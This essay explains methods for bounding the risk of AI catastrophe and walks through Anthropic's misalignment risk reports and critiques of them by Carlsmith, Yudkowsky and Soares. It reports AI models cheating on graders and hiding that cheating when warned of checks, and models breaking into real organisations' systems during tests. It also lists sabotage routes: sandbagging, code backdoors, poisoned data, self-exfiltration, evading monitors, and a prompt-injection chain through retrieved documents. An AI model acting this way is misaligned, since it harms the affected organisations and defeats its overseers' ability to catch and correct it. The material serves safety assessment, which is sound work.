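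Each map shows a single scenario, and Chin took the one for sudden loss of control from a work of fiction. A single scenario is enough for working out where a safeguard might help, but it is a problem for anyone adding up maxima. If an assessor shows that the chance of an AI killing everyone with bioweapons and drones is at most 0.01%, the chance of sudden loss of control could still be higher, because an AI could use other means. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable, and it moves the other ways of reaching the same outcome into the residual.

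Chin also describes each risk by seven features, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether the AI causes it through competence or through failure. An assessor can use these features to look for gaps in the list. For instance, Chin classifies none of the six risks as mainly due to incompetence, so the list has no obvious place for a system that makes mistakes while running something vital. Chin does not present the six risks or their scenarios as exhaustive, and assigns no probabilities. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests other techniques, including system-theoretic hazard analysis, which studies how people and machines keep a process under control.

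### Searching the features of the system

A collection of published scenarios will include few on topics people have written little about. Someone assessing a particular AI system can instead go through its features one at a time and ask what harm each could lead to. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* bases its method on this idea. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft, to estimate a system's risk from sequences of events and their probabilities.

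The method sorts "aspects" into four categories. *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as planning. *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about a dangerous subject, such as the weaknesses of computer networks. *Affordances* are what its surroundings let it do, for example through an internet connection. *Impact domains* are what it could harm, such as people's bodies, public institutions and ecosystems. The method then divides each category into groups, each group into aspects, and each aspect into specific hazards.

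For each aspect or group of aspects, the assessor goes through the following steps:

1. Hold everything else about the system fixed, imagine this aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what new harms become possible.
2. Consider harms that the system could cause by being good at something as well as harms it could cause by being bad at something. A system might plan very well, for example, and have little understanding of the side effects of its plans.
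3. Trace a chain of events forwards from the aspect to a harm, and also backwards from a serious harm to the aspects that would make it possible.
4. Estimate how likely the chain is and how bad the result would be.
5. Record the evidence and assumptions, and the reasons for thinking that the search has gone far enough, before moving on.

The paper illustrates a chain with an AI system that looks things up in a store of documents.

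| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its store |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker slips in a document containing hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and keeps it |
| How the risk spreads | The system retrieves the document during routine work and follows the instructions |
| Hazard close to the harm | The system sends sensitive data to an outsider |
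| Aspect that suffers the harm | People's privacy and security |

The assessor finds the likelihood by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps. In a hypothetical case, the chance that an attacker submits such a document is at most 20%, the chance that the system keeps it is at most 50%, and the chance that the system then sends out the data is at most 10%. The likelihood of this pathway is therefore at most 20% × 50% × 10% = 1%.

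Assessors rarely have evidence for figures this exact, so the method uses bands. There are nine bands for likelihood, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the top to less than one in a trillion at the bottom, and six for severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. The bands avoid false precision, but they can hide how quickly uncertainty grows along a chain. Suppose an assessor can only place the probability of each of three steps between 1% and 10%. The probability of the whole chain is then between 0.0001% and 0.1%, a thousandfold range, even though the range for each step is only tenfold. Anyone who wants an upper bound can use 0.1%.

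A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the final report card shows the highest level that any scenario reached. This makes the worst pathway easy to see but doesn't bound the total risk. If twelve pathways led to the same catastrophe, each with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the report card would show the same level for all twelve as for one of them. By the union bound, their combined probability could be as high as 1.2%. To use this method for a bounding argument, a developer would have to go back to the record of individual scenarios and add up the upper ends of their probability bands.

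According to the paper, it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, and its procedure is a structured way to sample them. The categories overlap on purpose, so one pathway may be counted twice, which is harmless for an upper bound because it can only raise the total. Harms that arise from combinations are harder to cover. Skill at logical reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network may each be harmless alone but together allow a serious attack. A system with 20 aspects has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. In the more thorough versions of the method, assessors go through the pairs, but they consider larger groups only when these are part of threats people already know of or can think up.

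At the end, the assessor can claim that somebody has considered every aspect on the list. This is better than a few familiar scenarios, and a reviewer can check it against the records. It does not show that the assessor found every pathway that starts from an aspect, and two teams might find different ones. When the paper came out, the tool for applying the method was still an early spreadsheet in its first user tests. The paper left measurements of hazard coverage and consistency between assessors to future studies.

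### Splitting by yes-or-no questions

Logic can guarantee that a list is complete. Any future in which people lose control of AI either does or does not involve some further event, so the question "does that event happen?" sorts all such futures into two groups and leaves none over. The assessor can then split either group again with another question. The groups never overlap, so their probabilities add up exactly to the total. (The same approach works on the opposite outcome, and some philosophers divide up the ways in which humanity could survive, which they call survival stories.)

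Sienicki and Sienicki use one such question. The outcome they are concerned with, E, is that AI leads to at least one of three permanent results: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their question is whether AI also brings about a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, C. If *p* is the probability of that catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent results given that it happens, then

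P(E) = *p*(1 − *Q*) + P(E and not C)

As a hypothetical example, if the catastrophe had a probability of at most 4% and humanity had at least a 75% chance of avoiding a permanent loss after it, the first term would be at most 4% × 25% = 1%. The formula does not require any events to be independent. It also separates how likely a disaster is from how likely we are to recover from one, two questions that people often merge.

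Anyone comparing safety measures has to consider the probability of catastrophe and the chance of recovery together. Suppose a new safeguard prevents most of the milder catastrophes but few of the worst. The probability of catastrophe might fall from 4% to 1%, while the chance of recovering from the remaining catastrophes falls from 75% to 50%. The probability of a catastrophe without recovery would then halve, from 1% to 0.5%, but someone looking only at the chance of recovery would think the safeguard had made things worse.

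The second term is for permanent losses without any such catastrophe, such as disempowerment through a gradual handover of decisions to AI. The two terms together are complete because such a catastrophe either happens or does not. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops the second term must explicitly assume that it is zero. They also discuss causes, including misaligned AI, misuse by people, failures within organisations and competitive pressure to deploy AI too soon, but they do not claim that these are complete, and they treat the causal routes they draw as illustrations.

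The second term is harder to limit. It covers every way of reaching permanent loss without a disaster, including gradual disempowerment and things nobody has thought of, and no single test can assess them all. For the branch with a disaster, an assessor can study what the disaster would do to electricity, food supplies or government, and how well societies have rebuilt after past ones.

More questions help only up to a point, as this small tree for loss of control shows:

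```
Loss of control: does an AI system act against its developer's intentions?
├─ Yes: does it have to evade monitoring to succeed?
│  ├─ Yes  → branch A
│  └─ No   → branch B
└─ No      → branch C
```

A developer can get evidence about branch A by having a model try to get past its monitors. Branch B covers cases in which people can see what the AI is doing but fail to stop it. The developer could examine these with emergency drills. Branch C covers all remaining cases. A further question would divide it in two, but one part would still be a catch-all.

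The guarantee also depends on everyone understanding the question the same way. Suppose one team sets an upper bound on the risk from civilisation-scale catastrophes and counts only those that kill at least 100 million people. A second team handles the other branch and leaves out everything that kills more than 10 million, believing that the first team has counted it. Neither team counts a disaster that kills 50 million and ends in permanent disempowerment, so the total is too low even though the formula is correct. Permanence is just as hard to define in a usable way, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later.

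### Coverage and assessability

The more precisely an assessor describes a pathway, the easier it is to assess and the less it covers. Take the escape of a model from its developer's computers. The narrowest version might be that the model copies itself to a rented server with a password it found in the company's code. Engineers can search the code for passwords, plant some to see whether the model uses them, and measure how quickly they notice a large transfer of data. They could defend a low maximum probability for this version, but it leaves out a model that persuades an employee to do the copying. "The model copies itself to outside computers" includes that case, but the engineers then have to consider people as well as passwords. "The model gets out of its developer's control by any means" covers every case, but no set of tests would show that its probability is below 0.3%.

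*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* faces a similar choice between breadth and depth, and favours breadth. It prefers "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for an organisation deciding which dangers to investigate, but less so for a developer trying to show that a risk is below 1%, because a mediocre answer may be off by more than one percentage point.

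An assessor can mix the methods by splitting the possibilities with one or two questions at the top, listing concrete scenarios under each answer, and adding an "other" to every list. Barrett and Baum's tree comes close to this. Its "other seed AI" is the answer "no" to the question of whether the seed AI is a novel design or a brain emulation. The mixed method is formally complete, and most of its items are specific enough to investigate, but the assessor still has to find a maximum for each "other". In the seed AI example, "other novel design" and "other seed AI" supplied 6 of the 30 percentage points. All the figures in that example were invented, but better evidence about brain scanning or neuromorphic AI would not help the assessor replace these two.

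## Anthropic's case that the pathways add up to a low risk

Anthropic has built the fullest bounding argument so far for AI systems already in use. It lists specific pathways, uses yes-or-no questions to divide the causes of harm, and includes a separate term for the residual risk. The company concludes that misalignment in its current models poses a low risk of catastrophe. It developed the argument to its present form over about ten months and several reports.

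### From the pilot to the August report

Anthropic began with a practice run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of that summer. They considered nine pathways and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

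The full report by Anthropic (2025) mainly covers one model, Claude Opus 4. Its evidence comes from capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring and experience with similar models. Anthropic considers this evidence strongly reassuring about pathways that require a model to work reliably for a long time without being caught, and less reassuring about others.

Two more reports followed in February 2026, by which time the list had shrunk to eight pathways. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covered one model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the *Risk Report* (2026) covered the whole company. Both start with what people should expect of a new model, given earlier models and the incentives in its training. They then turn to the alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether a model pursues goals its developers would reject. The Opus 4.6 report then argues that the model could not have undermined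 that assessment.

On 7 April Anthropic added an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the text to make clear that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and deals with three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the part on misalignment contains the sum explained here. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic uses both heavily for its own coding and for generating data, according to the Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Most of the argument is therefore about what the models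 might do inside the company. The details below are second-hand, chiefly from thezvi, who went through the argument claim by claim.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, now has a section on the timing, contents and external review of these reports. The August report appears to be the latest, since two recent reviews for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, still cover that edition. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, two weeks after Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section.

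### The eight pathways

The danger Anthropic has in mind is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen:

1. *Diffuse sandbagging on safety research.* The model holds back effort across many safety tasks, so the research goes worse than it could.
2. *Targeted undermining of safety research.* The model sabotages a particular piece of work, for example by falsifying the result of a safety test.
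3. *Code backdoors.* The model hides a weakness in software for a future misaligned model to exploit.
4. *Poisoned training data.* The model tampers with the data from which a future model will learn, so that the future model is misaligned too.
5. *Self-exfiltration.* The model copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside computers and runs there on its own.
6. *Persistent rogue internal deployment.* A copy of the model keeps running inside the company's own systems, where nobody knows about it or supervises it.
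7. *Undermining other AI developers.* The model sabotages research and development at another company with large resources.
8. *Undermining governments.* The model interferes with decisions inside a major government.

A falsified test or a poisoned dataset would kill people only indirectly, by making it more likely that some later system does. An assessor therefore has to estimate the expected harm from systems that do not exist yet.

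### The sum

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a model's individual computations, not of the model as a whole. In the definition thezvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The computation doesn't have to be observable. A model that silently works out how to spoil a safety test is performing a misaligned computation even if the answer it writes looks harmless.

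This definition lets the company sort harm into separate terms even though a single model may misbehave in several different ways. The total is the expected catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can:

```
total risk    =  covered + uncovered + engineered

covered risk  =  known
                 + unknown pervasive
                 + unknown context-dependent

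each kind     =  probability that it is present
                 × expected harm if it is present
                 × fraction of that harm left unmitigated
```

*Covered* risk comes from misalignment that emerged naturally in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. *Uncovered* risk, which earlier sections called the residual, comes from naturally emerging misalignment that causes harm by some other route. *Engineered* risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose, for instance by planting material in the training data.

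Within covered risk, misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it likely exists, usually because people have seen examples of it. It is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should have revealed it. It is *context-dependent* if it occurs only under conditions so narrow that training and testing could have missed them, such as when a model sabotages code only if a certain company's name appears.

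The two questions (known or unknown, pervasive or context-dependent) give four combinations, and Anthropic merges the two known ones, leaving three categories. It also limits the unknown kinds to *severe* misalignment, meaning misalignment that could contribute to at least one of the eight pathways. This limit excludes no covered risk, because all covered risk comes through those pathways.

Anthropic sets an upper limit on the risk from each kind of misalignment across all eight pathways together, rather than setting one for each pathway and adding them up. The pathways therefore only define what the argument covers, and Anthropic goes through them one at a time in a separate part of the report. Dividing the risk by cause makes sense because evidence that a model has no inclination to sabotage anything bears on all eight pathways, while a search for hidden weaknesses in code provides evidence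 about little besides backdoors.

The last factor, the unmitigated fraction, is easy to get wrong because it has to be a fraction of the harm, not of the incidents. Suppose a model makes ten sabotage attempts, of which nine would do 1 unit of damage each and one would do 91. Safeguards that stop only the nine small ones would prevent 90% of the attempts but only 9% of the harm. The factor would then be 91%, and an assessor who entered 10% would get a ceiling about nine times too low.

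### What each claim limits

Anthropic defends the sum with eight numbered claims.

| Claim | What it limits |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | No term directly; it supports the other claims |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The harm from known misalignment |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The probability of that kind |
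| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The probability and the harm of that kind |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and unknown context-dependent misalignment | The unmitigated fraction for both kinds |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | The unmitigated fraction for that kind |
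| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Uncovered risk |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Engineered risk |

**Covert capabilities.** A model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately get around the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and restrain it. Anthropic says its models are bad at the skills this would take: doing complicated reasoning without writing it down, keeping their plans out of their chain of thought (the working a model writes before it answers), disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. If so, failing to find misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it, and much of the rest of Anthropic's argument relies on the same kind of inference. thezvi thinks the models probably are bad at these skills for now, but he points out that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities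 might recognise a test and hide them.

**Known misalignment.** Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so it can't argue that the probability is low and argues instead that the harm is low. In the cases it has studied, the models seem to have been trying too hard to complete their assigned task, with no sign of a hidden aim. The company makes an exception for sandbagging, which is hard to detect because deliberate underperformance looks much like inability.

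**Unknown pervasive misalignment.** Here the argument rests mainly on probability, and Anthropic offers four lines of evidence:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle.
- The training that these particular models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
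- The alignment assessment gave it many chances to show itself, and it did not.

One experiment in the August report bears on the second and fourth of these. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase high scores by any means. As thezvi describes the results, the model cheated in new settings whenever there was a score or a grader to satisfy, but otherwise looked fairly well aligned. That supports Anthropic's case, because even bad training did not turn the model against people in general. But when the researchers presented an impossible coding task as a test for cheating, the model cheated much less, and often wrote in its reasoning that passing the test meant not cheating. When they told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. Its written reasoning revealed this, which is encouraging, but without that reasoning its score on the test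 would have been misleading.

Anthropic has Claude Mythos review the training tasks and judge whether any would reward a model for seeking power. thezvi calls this a good check but doubts that it works if a task is broken or if a model can succeed in a way the task's designers did not foresee.

Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on the evidence from earlier models and from the alignment assessment, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on the two lines of evidence about training. It reaches "very unlikely" by combining all four. This is legitimate if they are reasonably independent. If each cuts the odds of misalignment to a third, for example, together they cut them to 1/81. But all four depend on people noticing misalignment when it is there, and to the extent that the same misalignment could go unnoticed in all of them, the combined reduction is much smaller.

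**Unknown context-dependent misalignment.** The evidence is of the same types but weaker, because a rare behaviour is easier to miss, and Anthropic says it is less confident here. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. thezvi thinks the conclusion is probably true but that Anthropic supports it with little more than its own experience. He also objects to the category, because the narrow condition that triggers the misbehaviour could be the model's belief that nobody is testing it, or that it now has enough power to gain by acting, which is when misbehaviour would matter most.

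**Mitigation.** An automated system reviews much of the models' work inside the company after the event, and people look at the most worrying cases. Other safeguards block some actions before they take effect. For most threats, Anthropic argues in four steps:

1. A model that set out to do harm would probably make many attempts.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors.
3. The monitors would probably catch at least one.
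4. The company would then be able to prevent most of the harm.

Repetition can make up for a weak monitor. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching any one attempt, and a model made 60 attempts, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same, independent chance of discovery. A model that could identify gaps in the monitoring could make all 60 attempts there, which is another reason why the claim about covert capabilities matters. thezvi is concerned instead that Anthropic's staff might mistake an early attempt at sabotage for ordinary misbehaviour, because the company already detects and tolerates some.

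Catching one attempt out of 60 is enough only if people can undo the others. They can remove a weakness in code if they find it in time, but they may not be able to recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere. Anthropic therefore makes a separate argument for irreversible threats, which it expects to come mainly through self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment. It expects to detect and contain both. thezvi finds the reasoning on self-exfiltration unconvincing and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be harmless. Anthropic also argues that use by outside customers poses less risk than its own internal use.

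Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi doubts even this, because if misalignment were pervasive and undetected, Anthropic would badly misunderstand its own models and its safeguards would probably have missed the harm too. He seems right. This pathway can still add little to the total risk, but only if this kind of misalignment is itself very unlikely.

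**The two remaining terms.** On uncovered risk, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways are what it found. thezvi, among others, does not accept that they are enough. On engineered risk, Anthropic argues that planting a capable, hidden flaw in a model would be hard to do undetected, and that few people who could do it would want a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose, such as gaining an advantage over a competitor, and that it might then do far more damage than they intended.

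### The formula with numbers

Anthropic states its conclusions in words. To see how the formula works, suppose that an AI takeover counts as 1,000 units of harm and that an assessor has defended the following maxima, all of them invented:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if present | Unmitigated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.5% | 1,000 | 60% | 3.0 |
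| Unknown context-dependent | 10% | 30 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Covered risk | | | | 4.0 |
| Uncovered risk | | | | 0.5 |
| Engineered risk | | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 5.0 |

The ceiling is 5 units, which is as much expected harm as a 0.5% chance of takeover.

The second row uses 1,000 because none of the eight claims limits how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do, so an assessor who wants a ceiling has to assume the worst. This row therefore supplies 60% of the total, although it has by far the lowest probability. If "very unlikely" meant at most 2% instead of 0.5%, the row would rise to 12 and the total to 14. Better monitoring that halved the unmitigated fraction in the other two rows would lower the total only from 5.0 to 4.5. On these figures, the most valuable thing the company could do is improve its evidence that pervasive misalignment is absent.

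### Why divide the risk at all

Anthropic said it structured the pilot's analysis, rather than just asking a group of experts for one overall judgement of the risk, so that it could apply the same argument to later models with similar capabilities and risks. When a new model appears, staff can check which of the argument's conditions still hold. In the pilot, they found that the argument covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

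Dividing the risk also lets people use each piece of evidence where it is relevant. The staff who run the monitoring know a lot about how much harm would get past it, but may know little about whether a training process produces hidden goals. If they were asked for a single figure, they would have to guess at the part they don't know, and nobody else could tell which part of the answer was a guess.

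Critics may benefit most from splitting the risk into pathways. thezvi mostly accepts Anthropic's conclusions about known and pervasive misalignment, rejects its claim about mitigating the pervasive kind, and doubts its claims about uncovered and engineered risk. A reader who agrees with him can change those terms and keep the others. If Anthropic had given only a single overall judgement, he could have disagreed with it but not shown where it went wrong. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, which warned, as thezvi does, that developers who know what an assessment will measure may end up training models to do well on it.

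Despite this openness, thezvi came away slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed these were the best Anthropic had. He was also unimpressed by parts of the separate discussion of pathways. On code backdoors, for example, Anthropic says it believes mitigation should be possible and that it would invest the resources if necessary. He wants the company to say in advance what would make this necessary and what it would then do.

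### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's previous company-wide report rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". In August the company raised the rating to "low", Axios reports, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, three of which it had disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that its models had been taking tests of their hacking ability built by an outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake left the models connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

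The company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other cases as serious as these four. The September assessment leaves out a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic had not reviewed those transcripts when the August report came out.

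Since the models had been told they were in a simulation, the break-ins are weaker evidence that the models wanted to harm anyone than they are about how quickly Anthropic notices such incidents. thezvi points out that the company found them only when it went back to look, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tests were not part of the internal work that the monitoring argument mainly concerns, so the incidents do not refute that argument. But they make it harder to be confident that the company would catch at least one of a model's attempts at sabotage. The Hugging Face break-in also made Anthropic less sure of its conclusions from deliberately training models to misbehave.

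None of this led the company to recalculate any term in the sum. It says the claims still imply that covered risk is very low, but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of them. This was right because the chance of a mistake in a safety argument can be larger than the risk the argument is meant to bound. Still, the final rating is partly the kind of overall judgement that the decomposition was supposed to replace.

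thezvi notices that Anthropic could hardly have kept the old rating anyway. The company claims only that engineered risk is "low", and the ceiling on a sum of harms can't be lower than the ceiling on one of its parts. Adding up words also has a problem that adding up numbers doesn't. Five terms that are each "low" may or may not have a low total, depending on how low each one is, and thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low", while he is inclined to call the risk "medium".

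## The dispute over multiplying stages and adding routes

Anthropic multiplies the factors within each kind of misalignment, then adds the results across kinds. Some people who study AI risk think the balance between multiplying and adding largely determines the estimate. A catastrophe tends to look unlikely if six things have to happen in a row and likely if any one of six failures would cause it, but a writer can often describe the same catastrophe either way.

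### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them.

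He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
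| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was particularly unsure about the third premise. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many systems that would seek power, and a system can hide its aims only if it cares about being deployed and nobody detects the deception. But a company might misjudge a very profitable system, or knowingly take the risk to keep up with competitors. On the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the loss of all human power.

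He rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but small increases in the premises' probabilities would be enough to produce it. For example, the product doubles if the first five are 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%.

All these figures are best guesses, so their product isn't an upper bound. When Carlsmith tried high-end estimates for the premises, the product came to about 40%. That is closer to an upper bound, though he didn't offer it as one.

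### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, thinks that people who multiply stages usually end up with too low a number. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015 about Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver divided the route to the nomination into six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each:

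0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

or 2% after rounding. Trump won the nomination the next year. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since 2% events do happen, but Yudkowsky's complaint is about the method, and he makes three separate charges against it.

One criticism is that people treat optional stages as required. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the chance that the outcome happens through every stage on the list, so it leaves out any route that skips one. Carlsmith gives examples from his own argument, where someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks some of his three properties might still seek power. This criticism has little force against Silver, because a candidate can't easily skip part of a primary campaign.

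The charge that fits Silver better is failure to condition on the earlier stages. Once a candidate has survived five stages that he was expected to fail, he is probably much stronger than anyone thought, and his chance at the sixth should be far above 50%. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a candidate has some strength the experts have missed, in which case he survives any stage 95% of the time. Otherwise he survives any stage 35% of the time. Before the race, the chance for any one stage taken by itself is

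25% × 95% + 75% × 35% = 50%

and six of these multiplied together give 1.6%. But the chance of surviving all six is

25% × 0.95⁶ + 75% × 0.35⁶ ≈ 18.5%

which is about twelve times as high. The correct figures for the six stages, each given success in the earlier ones, are 50%, 64%, 78%, 87%, 92% and 94%. A forecaster may know that the later figures should rise and still not raise them enough, because it is hard to imagine how much one's view would change after a run of surprises.

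Finally, Yudkowsky objects that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If a forecaster never goes above 90% for any stage, their estimate for an event with ten stages can't exceed 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, even if the event is certain to happen. Someone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can therefore add more stages.

### Whether multiplying is a mistake

Multiplying is valid for any number of stages, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having occurred. Any fallacy would be in the numbers people put in, or in reading the product as the chance of the outcome by *any* route.

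Carlsmith discusses all three problems in his report. He accepts that catastrophes can happen without all his premises being true, so he calls estimates based on them lower bounds. But he says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that even one premise was false, so he doesn't seem to think that most of the risk comes from other routes. On the other two problems, he replies that a forecaster who uses very few premises, or goes straight to the conclusion, can overlook how many separate things have to happen. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some outcomes do have many requirements.

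As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. The systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). That gives

65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%

which is close to the original. The number of stages seems to have made little difference to him. He admits the check is weak, since he had grown used to thinking in six premises, and he had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions. They are not perfectly consistent even so. The shorter version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers everything in the longer version and a bit more, and its probability should be at least 5.1%. The gap is too small to matter, but it runs in the opposite direction to the one Yudkowsky's charge would predict.

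The three mistakes affect a bounding argument differently. If an assessor treats an optional stage as required, the product may still be a correct maximum for the pathway as described, and the routes that skip the stage go into the residual. Failing to condition and avoiding high probabilities are worse because they make the maximum itself too low.

Anthropic runs this risk when it argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe. If a model has got sabotage past the company's monitors, then either the model is more capable or the monitoring is worse than Anthropic believed, and either would make the next step easier too. The limit for each later step has to hold for a model that has succeeded at the earlier ones, and tests on models that fail at the first step provide little evidence about that.

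### What has to go right

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, looks at the question from the other end. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argues that a lot of things have to go right if humanity is to survive artificial general intelligence. He puts them in three groups:

- *The state of the world.* There has to be some way of using early systems that stops others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way.
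- *The technical work.* Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a real system to study.
- *The organisation.* The team that gets there first has to care about safety in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and avoid leaking the technology.

Soares thinks ruin from misaligned AI is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes. He leaves deliberate misuse out of this figure.

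This argument reverses Carlsmith's by treating survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that requires several things to happen. If survival requires A, B and C, the failure of any one of them is enough for ruin, so the argument is conjunctive about survival and disjunctive about ruin. Multiplying the probabilities then lowers the chance of survival instead of the chance of ruin. If there are twelve independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is only 0.8¹² ≈ 7%.

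Suppose somebody who knows nothing about AI answers "50%" to every question. Their answers give a 1.6% chance of catastrophe if the questions are Carlsmith's six premises, and a 99.98% chance if the questions are about twelve requirements for survival. The person's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how somebody else divided up the question.

Soares expected the objection that he was committing the same fallacy in reverse. He agrees that his requirements are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their individual probabilities, and however many problems he lists, it can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. In the example with twelve requirements, suppose there is a 25% chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 98% chance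 of meeting each one, and a 75% chance that it has only a 74% chance of meeting each. Each requirement still has an 80% chance of being met on its own, but the chance of meeting all twelve rises from 7% to about 22%.

This is a fair answer, but it means the figure of 90% now rests mainly on Soares's low opinion of how people handle new dangers, not on his list. His main evidence for that opinion is the US government's response to COVID-19. A reader who thinks better of our institutions can accept every item on the list and still reach a much lower figure. A commenter called titotal added that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If it might fail, people could survive without meeting all the requirements.

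A writer can also make a risk look too high by adding up routes. If ten routes each have a 10% chance, their probabilities add up to 100%, but by the inequalities at the start, the chance that at least one occurs could be anything from 10% to 100%. A long list of moderately likely routes is therefore weak evidence of high risk unless the writer also shows that the routes don't overlap much.

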